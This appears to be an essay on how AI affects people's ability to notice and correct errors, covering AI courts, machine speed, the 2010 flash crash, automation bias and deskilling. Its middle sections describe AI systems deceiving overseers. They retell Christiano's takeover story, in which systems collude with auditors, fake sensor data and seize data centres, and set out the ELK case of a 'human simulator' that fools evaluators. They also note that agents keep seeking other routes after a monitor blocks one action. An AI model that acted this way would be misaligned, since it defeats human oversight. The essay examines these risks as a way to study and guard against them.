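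Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, against 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending there in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. In a district with the median share of judges in the first group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have made the rulings worse, though some losing parties may have been unable to afford an appeal.

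About 1.85 million of the pending cases were in trial courts. If each of the 118 courts in the experiment resolved 1,848 more cases a year, together they would resolve about 218,000 more, enough to clear that backlog in eight or nine years if people brought no more cases than before. This gain did not require handing decisions to AI. Judges still decided the cases and used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so the experiment supports giving judges AI more directly than it supports replacing them.

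However, people may well bring more cases. Applications under Latvia's debt procedure had grown two and a half times in two years even before the latest automation. AI also makes it easier to write long submissions. A Tallinn court fined ten plaintiffs a total of €600 for citing studies that did not exist, according to ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*. The court's chair complained that judges still have to read all the AI-written "ballast". A court under that pressure has a strong reason to let AI read the submissions and then decide the cases.

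Simpler procedures can also save time. Villu Kõve, the president of Estonia's Supreme Court, visited courts in Ireland and Norway and was embarrassed to find that their run-down courthouses often handled cases more efficiently than Estonia's digital system. In ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*, he describes judges who hear simple disputes aloud, sometimes in five minutes. Estonia has more judges per person than Ireland (one for every 5,200 people, compared with one for every 28,000), yet a substantive civil dispute in its Harju District Court took an average of 413 days. A five-minute hearing doesn't suit every case, but it might be enough for Marta's.

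If AI courts hear cases like hers, cheap appeals could help correct the rule as well as the individual fine. If contesting a fine were free, perhaps 300 of the 400 relatives would object for the same reason. The AI courts might reject every objection, but a human judge who received a monthly list of the most common rejected arguments would see repaid loans near the top. She could hear one case in person, with lawyers who do not rely on the model, and her ruling would bind the software. The system could then refund all 400 people overnight, including those who never appealed, which human courts rarely manage. The state would have to keep training and paying judges who can overrule the software. Posner gives another reason to keep them. When a case is so close that it could go either way, he would rather have a person "flip the coin", because people can then dispute the choice.

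## The speed of events

A human judge who reviews an AI court's decisions from a monthly list can correct the court only once a month. If the court decides 100,000 cases a year, it settles about 8,300 more before the next list arrives. The delay is a bigger problem if an AI system also rewrites the tax code every few weeks, because the judge may spend a month on a rule that is no longer in force.

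Three speeds matter. The first is how fast machines take single actions, such as deciding a case or selling a share. The second is how fast society changes as new technologies, firms and rules replace old ones. The third is how fast people can correct a mistake, which includes noticing it, explaining it and deciding what to do.

Fast machines and fast social change do little harm if correction keeps pace with them. When machines act much faster than people can correct them, the harm accumulates. If a benefits agency makes 200 payments a day, all of them wrong, and takes 65 days to fix the mistake, it will make 13,000 wrong payments. An automated agency making 10,000 a day will make 650,000 in the same time. To do no more harm than the slow agency, it would have to fix the mistake in about 31 hours. When society changes too fast, a problem may have changed by the time people find the right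 answer to it.

### Why people become the slow step

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Yet Anthropic also found that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

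A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that anyone could gain by removing the wait:

speed-up = 1/(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the total time that disappears. If a ten-hour session consists of eight hours of waiting and two of work, removing the wait gives p = 0.8. The session would then take two hours, which is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as fast.

The more people are removed from the work, the more speed is gained by removing the rest. Cutting the wait for people from eight hours to four shortens the session from ten hours to six, which makes it 1.7 times as fast. Cutting the other four hours shortens it from six to two, which makes it three times as fast again. The gain also grows as models improve. If the agent can do its two hours of work in one, people account for eight hours out of nine, and removing them would make the session nine times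 as fast. Pistillo and colleagues use the same law to argue that each step AI companies keep in human hands holds them back more and more. A manager can follow this logic without wanting to be rid of people, just by looking for whatever is holding up the work.

Agents already need less steering. According to an earlier count by Anthropic, the number of actions its programming tool Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months.

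Fivefold is the maximum, though, and most companies would gain less. Other things still slow the work down once people are no longer involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which one Claude session managed agents building 11 features for his phone app. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, so even an infinitely fast model would have saved less than four hours. He made a few changes, and the next run produced twice as many features.

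Human review can also take longer when AI helps write the code. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which found that developers wrote 30% more code with AI but did not significantly increase the amount of software they finished. The average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48.

It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. If an agent finishes at midnight and sits idle until its owner arrives at nine, the wait may not have delayed anything that anybody needed. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the Anthropic study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

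Waiting for a person's reply slows an agent down, but the reply also gives it direction, without which it may quickly finish the wrong task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 programming sessions, found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Peter McCrory, one of the researchers behind the workforce study, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that human direction is worth more on the most complex tasks, because Claude tends to struggle most with those.

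If an unsupervised AI session takes two hours instead of ten, a company can tolerate four failures in every five attempts and still get the work as soon on average, provided that the failures are harmless and reliably detected. Both conditions often hold for a web page but are much less likely to hold for a benefits claim, where a failure harms the claimant and the agency may never hear about it.

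People who stay involved have too much to read. According to Hochstein, an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours, more than ten working weeks, to read what their agents produce in one week. Agents are also bad at signalling what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children, who can plead as desperately for help with a juice box as with a bleeding finger.

### The flash crash

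For about two decades, machines have been trading shares faster than people can react. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The staffs of the two American market regulators published their explanation of the 6 May 2010 stock market crash on 30 September, 147 days later. A mutual fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and sold them on to one another, which raised the volume even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In one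 stretch of 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

If the worst of the fall lasted five minutes, regulators took more than 40,000 times as long to explain it, and their explanation was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

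Most sudden price movements are much shorter. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day. According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), a movement counted as a crash if the price fell at least ten times in a row, and by at least 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds, and as a spike if it rose in the same way. Many events were far quicker, with crashes over in less than 650 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues argued that at these speeds the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

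The cause of these events is less certain than their speed. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) discusses another possible mechanism, in which one large order, perhaps from a human trader, moves the price. Either way, people would have no time to step in. The trading record can also be misleading afterwards. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) examines half a second of trading in shares of the oil company Suncor, during which successive trades reached the market-wide record at the same moment. An investigator who relied on that record alone could get the sequence of events wrong.

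Still, the stock market kept working through more than 18,000 of these events, so machines can act faster than anyone can follow and not cause a disaster. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* suggests that small breaks like these might add up to a large one, since share indices seemed to become more volatile as the number of breaks rose. But the period includes the financial crisis of 2008, which could have caused both the breaks and the volatility.

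AI agents can leave behind far more to examine than a list of prices. According to the research site MINT, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week in July 2026. Outside investigators spent six days at the company before publishing their account on 26 August. In another case, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous mathematical problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything those agents wrote. A computer can verify the proof without anyone reading all of it, but there is seldom a similar shortcut for finding out why an economy or a court system went wrong.

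### A century of change in a decade

Share trading became thousands of times faster without speeding up the rest of life. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up society as well. They argue that once AI can do much of what human researchers do, it is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even if companies stopped adding computing power and AI systems did not speed up their own improvement.

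MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. They say that even at half the present rate of improvement, AI could overtake all human researchers and then grow by another factor of a million within ten years. Their argument requires this increase in effort to make progress only ten times as fast, so it allows for steeply diminishing returns.

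A parliament that sits for four years would then go through 40 years' worth of change between elections. It would be as if representatives elected in 1986, before the World Wide Web existed, were still in office in 2026. To keep the amount of change per term as it is now, the country would have to vote about every five months. A public inquiry that took a year would publish its findings after a decade's worth of change.

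The history of nuclear weapons gives an idea of what this would be like. Almost 30 years passed between December 1938, when physicists discovered that uranium atoms could be split, and July 1968, when governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. At ten times the speed, Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis would all fall within three years. The main treaty negotiations alone took about three years. If diplomats still needed that long, another 30 years' worth of change would happen before they finished.

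MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many decisions to arrive "in rapid succession", including ones about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that AI makes possible, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, so a parliament that got one wrong might be unable to correct it later.

Other people expect much less change. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told Wiblin in October 2025 that there was a good chance the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's does from that of hunter-gatherers. She also set out the case against this. Leading economies have grown at about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and electricity, radio and computers never raised that rate. Things also tend to take longer than planned. But growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so the rate can change.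 Much depends on whether AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots, including the physical work.

Amdahl's law supports the doubters. To finish projects ten times as fast, people would have to cut 90% of the time they take. Suppose a new drug needs three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials and approval. Even if AI did the research instantly, the other seven years would remain, so the drug would arrive only 1.4 times as fast. The factory owners in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's example faced a similar delay, because they had to redesign whole buildings before they benefited from electricity.

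Many projects can go ahead at once, which weakens this objection. A hundred drugs could go through seven-year trials at the same time, which might amount to a century's worth of medicine even though no single drug arrived much sooner. Parliament would have plenty of warning about each drug but far more to decide in any year. Some projects also hardly depend on the physical world. A new financial product, cyberattack or method of persuasion can spread as soon as somebody has written it, so the speed-up would probably be very uneven, with the least warning about changes of this kind.

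### Brakes and speed limits

People can abolish legal delays, unlike physical ones. Latvia's automated debt procedure can take 37 days, and the debtor may object during 30 of them. That is about 81% of the time, almost the same share as the waiting in Claude sessions. If the legislature dropped the objection period, creditors could get their orders in 7 days instead of 37. But that period, which would look idle to a consultant measuring the procedure, is the debtor's only chance to say that the debt doesn't exist.

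A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a system when something crosses a set limit, which lets machines run fast the rest of the time. One helped to end the flash crash by stopping trading in the falling futures contracts at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds at 2:45 that afternoon. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Nobody had to work out what was happening in those five seconds, which would have been impossible, because people had written the rule beforehand at their own pace. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. By June, more than three months before the official explanation, regulators had approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10% in five minutes.

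People can sometimes correct a fast system without understanding it, by setting a limit at which it stops, but the limit is hard to set well. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors hurried to sell before the market closed, which helped push prices down to the limit. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it.

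Markets are also unusually easy to stop. Everyone can see the price from second to second, a short pause hurts few people, and exchanges can cancel trades. A benefits agency can't pause its payments with so little harm. If a court system gradually misreads a statute, no number suddenly falls, so nobody would know where to set the threshold for a pause.

AI companies already have something like circuit breakers. Pistillo and colleagues report that some monitors can block an agent's action but generally stop only that one action, so the agent can keep looking for another way. Monitors that blocked more would slow the work down. Staff are supposed to dismiss a warning or pause the agent within 30 minutes, but in the September incident OpenAI took two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues point out that long delays may lead companies to let AI agents shut down other agents. That would be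 much faster, but it would also hand one more decision to AI.

Governments or companies could instead limit how fast a system may run. The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that the fastest traders cannot exploit everyone else. This protects slower machines, but a person needs several hundred times as long to react. A delay that gave people time to intervene would have to last minutes, or days for a decision like a court order. An exchange that adopted such a delay alone would lose its customers, so the delay would work only if rivals had to adopt it too, as with proposals to slow AI development.

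AI might also help people correct mistakes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting to prepare now, and they list better collective decision-making as one of the opportunities AI brings. Cotra wants companies to move AI labour onto problems like this once AI automates AI research. She warns that there may then be a year or less before superintelligence that people cannot control. None of the companies has said what share of its AI labour it would move.

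AI would probably speed up noticing and explaining problems the most. Suppose it takes 100 days to correct a bad rule: 30 to notice the problem, 40 to explain it, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to carry out the decision. If AI cut the first 70 days to almost nothing, correction would be about 3.3 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, people would also have to decide and act within ten days.

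Parliaments can pass laws quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, Britain's parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, more than 300 pages long, six days after ministers introduced it. Few members can have studied it closely. An AI assistant could have summarised every clause in minutes, but members would still have needed time to hear from the people the law would affect, argue with each other and change their minds. If legislators had to pass a bill like that every week, they would soon depend on the summaries, and on whoever or whatever checked them.

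## What it means to understand one's own society

Anyone who fears that people will lose their understanding of a society run by AI has to answer the obvious objection that nobody understands modern society now, so there is no understanding to lose. Hardly anyone could explain how the electricity grid stays balanced, why rents rose last year or what most of the tax code is for. Even a legislator may vote on a 300-page bill after reading only a summary.

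How much the objection proves depends on what it means to understand a society. Epistemic grip combines four abilities, and people can have some without the others. They can know facts, such as the fact that 9% of workers in a coastal region are unemployed. They can predict changes, such as a rise in that rate next winter. They can understand causes, such as the closure of a shipyard whose main customer went bankrupt. They can also find and correct errors, for example by discovering that the official figure omits people on training courses, or by ending a job scheme that doesn't work.

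Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Isaac Newton explained the tides, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Seismologists, by contrast, know what causes earthquakes but cannot predict when the next one will come.

Self-government depends most on finding and correcting errors. Voters can dismiss a government during a recession without any theory of recessions, but they need some facts from sources the government does not control, or they might never learn that things had gone badly. Somebody also has to understand causes well enough to propose something better. Prediction matters most for irreversible mistakes, which people have to catch in advance. People must also be able to compare what is happening with what they want, since a policy that meets all its targets is still a mistake if the targets were wrong.

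### Why nobody understands society now

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that it can be reasonable to believe things without understanding them. A patient may believe her cardiologist's diagnosis although she could not carry out the tests, judge their quality or even follow an explanation of them. She has no evidence about her heart, but she does have evidence that the cardiologist has done the work needed to know. Hardwig thinks this makes her belief rational, and that she would do worse by reading up on her symptoms and diagnosing herself. She can ask other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, but then she is relying on them, and any such chain of reliance must end with somebody who has the evidence.

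Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data, and one group spent about 60 on roughly a third of the analysis. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers, to measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or only the group knows it. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting this idea uncritically may open a gap between knowledge and understanding.

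Some useful knowledge never reaches an expert. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners who work from statistics cannot take account of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which lorry has room for another crate this afternoon. They have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". On Hayek's account, prices then coordinate these people's decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and everyone who uses it has a reason to use less. Buyers and sellers can therefore correct the shortage without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

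The political scientist Henry Farrell and a co-author extend this idea to governments in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Society is too complicated for anyone to grasp, so markets, bureaucracies and democracies all rely on simplified pictures of it. They call a price, a census category or an opinion poll a "coarse-graining", meaning that it keeps some features of society and leaves out the rest.

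A simplification can leave out details that matter a great deal to somebody. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade required wheat to be at least 90% clean. The owner of a grain elevator could buy 1,000 bushels that were 98% clean at the top price and 1,000 that were 84% clean at a lower one. Mixed together, they would be 91% clean, so he could sell all 2,000 bushels as top-grade wheat. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a scheme that looked technical and was hard to explain.

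Farrell and his co-author regard AI as another technology of this kind, and think that tales of superintelligence distract from its actual effects. They expect junior officials to manipulate the reports AI writes about them, much as they now manipulate statistics. That is plausible, but AI may be harder to check than earlier technologies. A suspicious buyer could open a sack of wheat, whereas an AI model, as they acknowledge, may give no sign that a case is unlike those in its training data, and some of its internal categories may match no human concept. They also call it a mistake to see large models as agents in the making, but this is harder to maintain about the agents that already carry out most of the research work at some AI companies than about a program that summarises text.

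### What people could still lose

People may be able to correct society even if nobody understands all of it. To some extent, though not fully, nearly every part of society today has someone who understands it, whom others can question, and who has rivals with different interests.

There are some parts of society that nobody understands. Joseph Weizenbaum made this complaint about large programs in 1976, and economists still disagree about the flash crash of 2010. It is closer to the truth to say that a competent person could usually investigate a part if it mattered enough. Hardwig notes that scientists seldom repeat each other's experiments, but they do when a result is important and looks suspicious.

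Hardwig thinks a layperson's questions expose only the more obvious frauds. The layperson can still reasonably refuse to believe an expert whose income depends on the conclusion, or who is covering for colleagues. He adds that such biases matter less among experts, because experts can test the argument itself and biased colleagues "will be found out". So the layperson's trust depends on other experts being able to follow the argument and having some reason to attack it.

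Rivals help only if their interests differ. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the big credit-rating agencies competed, but the banks that issued mortgage securities paid them all, and all the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later failed.

Farrell and his co-author also discuss a far worse case, Maoist China. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. People staffed every part of that system. The peasants knew how little food there was, but they had no safe way to contradict the reports.

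The famine shows that a society can lose track of its own condition without any machines. It also answers the objection, because other countries have survived poor harvests without mass starvation even though nobody understood them any better. Those countries were better at getting bad news to someone who could act on it. A society can lose that ability even if its people never understood it in any broader sense.

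Several independent AI systems might supply the criticism that human rivals supply now. Hardwig's argument doesn't require the expert at the end of the chain to be human. Models from three companies could audit the same ministry every night, with no careers to protect. But, as with AI appeal courts, models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Their developers would also have to reward them for finding real faults, because a system rewarded for alarming people will learn to do that instead.

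People also need a way to tell which system is right. Suppose one factory in a hundred secretly makes weapons, and a watchdog system flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. A flag then raises the chance that a factory makes weapons from 1% to about 8%, which is enough to justify an inspection. If the watchdog instead flagged nearly every factory, a flag would leave the chance at about 1%. To learn how accurate the watchdog is, people have to inspect some factories themselves or use another method that doesn't depend on it. Rival AI systems could therefore serve as watchdogs wherever people can settle a fair sample of the disputes. Experiments would have to show how often people can do this for work beyond their own ability.

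### When every indicator looks good

In 2021 Paul Christiano wrote a story about a society that loses track of what its AI systems do while everything it measures improves. The systems build factories, choose investments and design weapons. At first people can see why a plan makes sense. Later they judge plans only by results, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive in war games. This goes wrong in small ways. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter, though it brought in no money. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that all seems well there.

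People correct each of these failures. They penalise an adviser if a fraud later comes to light, use the revised figures when somebody corrects an audit, and check on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and add cameras to watch the existing ones. The systems learn to avoid anything that somebody would eventually report as a problem. Meanwhile, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives get their talking points from AI. People are healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have. A country could still shut everything down, but its military would fall hopelessly behind.

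Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report mentions the failure. Machines break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Better measurement works for most of the story, so people keep relying on it. It eventually fails because every new measure becomes part of what the systems learn to satisfy. A system can keep a camera showing a peaceful city either by keeping the peace or by controlling the camera. Keeping the peace may be easier while the system is weak, but controlling the camera may become easier as it grows more capable, and the recording will look the same. Another camera helps only if somebody has thought of a kind of trouble that the existing cameras would miss, and people are slow to think of these.

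A reader asked Christiano why an AI inspector would not earn a reward by exposing the plot. He answered that people would train systems to explain such dangers, so the plot could succeed only if people still failed to see what was wrong with it after someone had pointed out every catch. In the story, watchdogs warn people, but the sceptical ones always claim to have found a problem and the others never do, so people stop listening.

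Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He also thought people would probably have more time than in the story, where they have about three years from the point where the world becomes strange.

The story understates how much people can learn about their society without sensors. They know whether they are hungry, ill or afraid to speak, and a government can telephone 1,000 households or send somebody to visit. This protects people fairly well against a society that is already making them miserable, provided that the information can spread, but much less against a danger that nobody has felt yet. For example, when people in the story take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of components they cannot identify, and they can't tell whether it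 makes household goods or weapons.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a small-scale example of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each possible plan, it predicts what a camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan that scores highest. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let him swap the diamond for a convincing fake. If the two predicted videos look identical, both plans get the same score.

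Adding cameras gives less protection against the vault's own system than against a burglar. A burglar with an independent one-in-ten chance of fooling each of six cameras would fool all six only once in a million attempts. But the vault's system searches for a plan whose predicted pictures look good on all six, so a plan that fools all six counts as a success. Christiano and colleagues still think it sensible to have many independent sensors, but they object to relying on them, partly because the sensors may fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also think it dangerous to need ever more sensors as protection against the system that guards the vault.

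They would rather ask the system. To predict what the camera will show after somebody tampers with it, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. People could therefore train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

Two ways of answering fit that training equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the vault implies, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead people, and people have no correct answers to train with in those cases. Adding more cases that people can judge correctly would therefore not separate the two. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. People could use AI assistants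 to improve their own knowledge and then judge harder cases, but the vault system may still learn things with less computation than the assistants need to explain them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives whatever the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Their theorem covers training that looks only at behaviour and does not favour one fully capable system over another. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make one in some other situation, such training cannot guarantee an honest system, because it may instead produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators do make mistakes during training, and a system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluators.

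The theorem does not give the odds of a bad result. Training might favour honest systems in practice, for instance because translating is simpler than simulating a person. But Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and real systems may divide it differently. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind the vault example, said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it had no solution for the worst case, and that such cases might or might not come up in practice.

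### Complexity, dependence and deception

Suppose a health ministry's AI system reports that hospital waiting lists have halved. The report may be true and complete, yet the cause may be forty thousand small changes to staffing and transport that no person could follow. The ministry then no longer understands its own hospitals because the changes are too complex. Christiano explained in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI could make this common, because the systems are fast and numerous and have seen far more data about their field than any person. People often need to understand a field quite well before they can use AI in it, but they may automate that step too. The ministry can respond by changing fewer things at once, or by splitting the system into parts that people can test separately. Honest explanations from AI would also help a lot.

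The minister may instead get a clear one-page explanation from an AI system, and it may be correct. But if her staff have no other way to check it, they would have accepted a wrong explanation just as readily. This is loss through dependence, and a better explanation doesn't fix it. The ministry needs independent sources of knowledge, such as analysts who can still do the work themselves or inspectors who visit hospitals unannounced. These cost money even in years when the AI explanation turns out to be right, so a ministry short of money will be tempted to cut them.

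The lists may also have halved because the system moved patients into a category called "under review", which no longer counts as waiting. The minister has then lost track of the lists because she was deceived, whether or not the system has anything like an intention to deceive. A human simulator would answer her questions with whatever she would believe, so asking for more explanations could leave her worse off. Telephoning 500 patients would expose this trick, but catching subtler ones would require finding out why the system produces reassuring reports.

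The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sketches a way to do this. Researchers would start with cases where they know the diamond is in the vault, and explain from the model's internal workings why it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. They would then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. If a thief has swapped in a perfect fake, the camera shows the same picture, but the model predicts it for a different reason. Unlike another camera, this method could warn researchers of a trick nobody had thought of beforehand. But it is unfinished. When the Alignment Research Center published the plan, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

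## Whether people can check work they could not do themselves

Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's internal workings why it gives a particular answer, so people mostly have to judge AI systems by checking their work. Many governments already rely on such checks. They let an algorithm recommend a decision, such as whether to investigate a family for child neglect, as long as an official can overrule it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

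### Officials who can overrule a machine

These policies assume that officials can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Green concludes from the research that they mostly can't. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, but often to detain people the software would release. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their algorithm's errors.

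An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that catching them is harder than the staff's original job. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer who catches half of its 50 mistakes corrects 25. But if she overturns one in 20 of the correct decisions, she adds about 48 new mistakes, raising the total from 50 to about 73. Her review reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than one in 38 of the correct decisions.

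An explanation from the algorithm doesn't reliably help a reviewer check its recommendation. In several studies Green cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. People seem to do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Most of this research is about programs that produce a score or a prediction, so it may not fully apply to AI models that can answer a reviewer's questions.

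Expertise only partly protects people against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions, the experiment measures how often radiologists follow a bad suggestion, not how often real software makes one.

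Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit or a job, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

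Awareness may not be enough. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Article 14 also doesn't say what share of errors the overseers must catch. Green proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it can use the algorithm. Otherwise, he warns, the official who signs takes the blame for a system that her superiors chose. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

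### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on AI may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648).

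A drop of six percentage points within months is alarming in doctors with that much experience, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The doctors were also performing many more colonoscopies by then and may have been hurried or tired. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI fails for a day would be worse off that day than one that never had it.

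People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a software library they had not used before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading it and understanding the ideas behind it. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

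The group with AI scored 17% lower, which Shen and Tamkin describe as two grade points. It was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the group without AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Some participants spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

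How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who handed it the whole job finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39% on the quiz. Those who let it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The 26 people were split across six patterns of use, so each average covers only about four people, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Still, the results suggest that companies could keep much of the learning by giving people a few more minutes, though companies under pressure remove that sort of delay.

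Losing a skill is often harmless. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, and ships still reach port, because a navigator can compare the satellite position with a lighthouse or a second receiver. The loss matters more when the skill was the only way to notice an error. A hospital could keep its doctors' skills up by having them work without AI one day a week, but the patients they saw that day might get worse care.

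### Conversations with Claude

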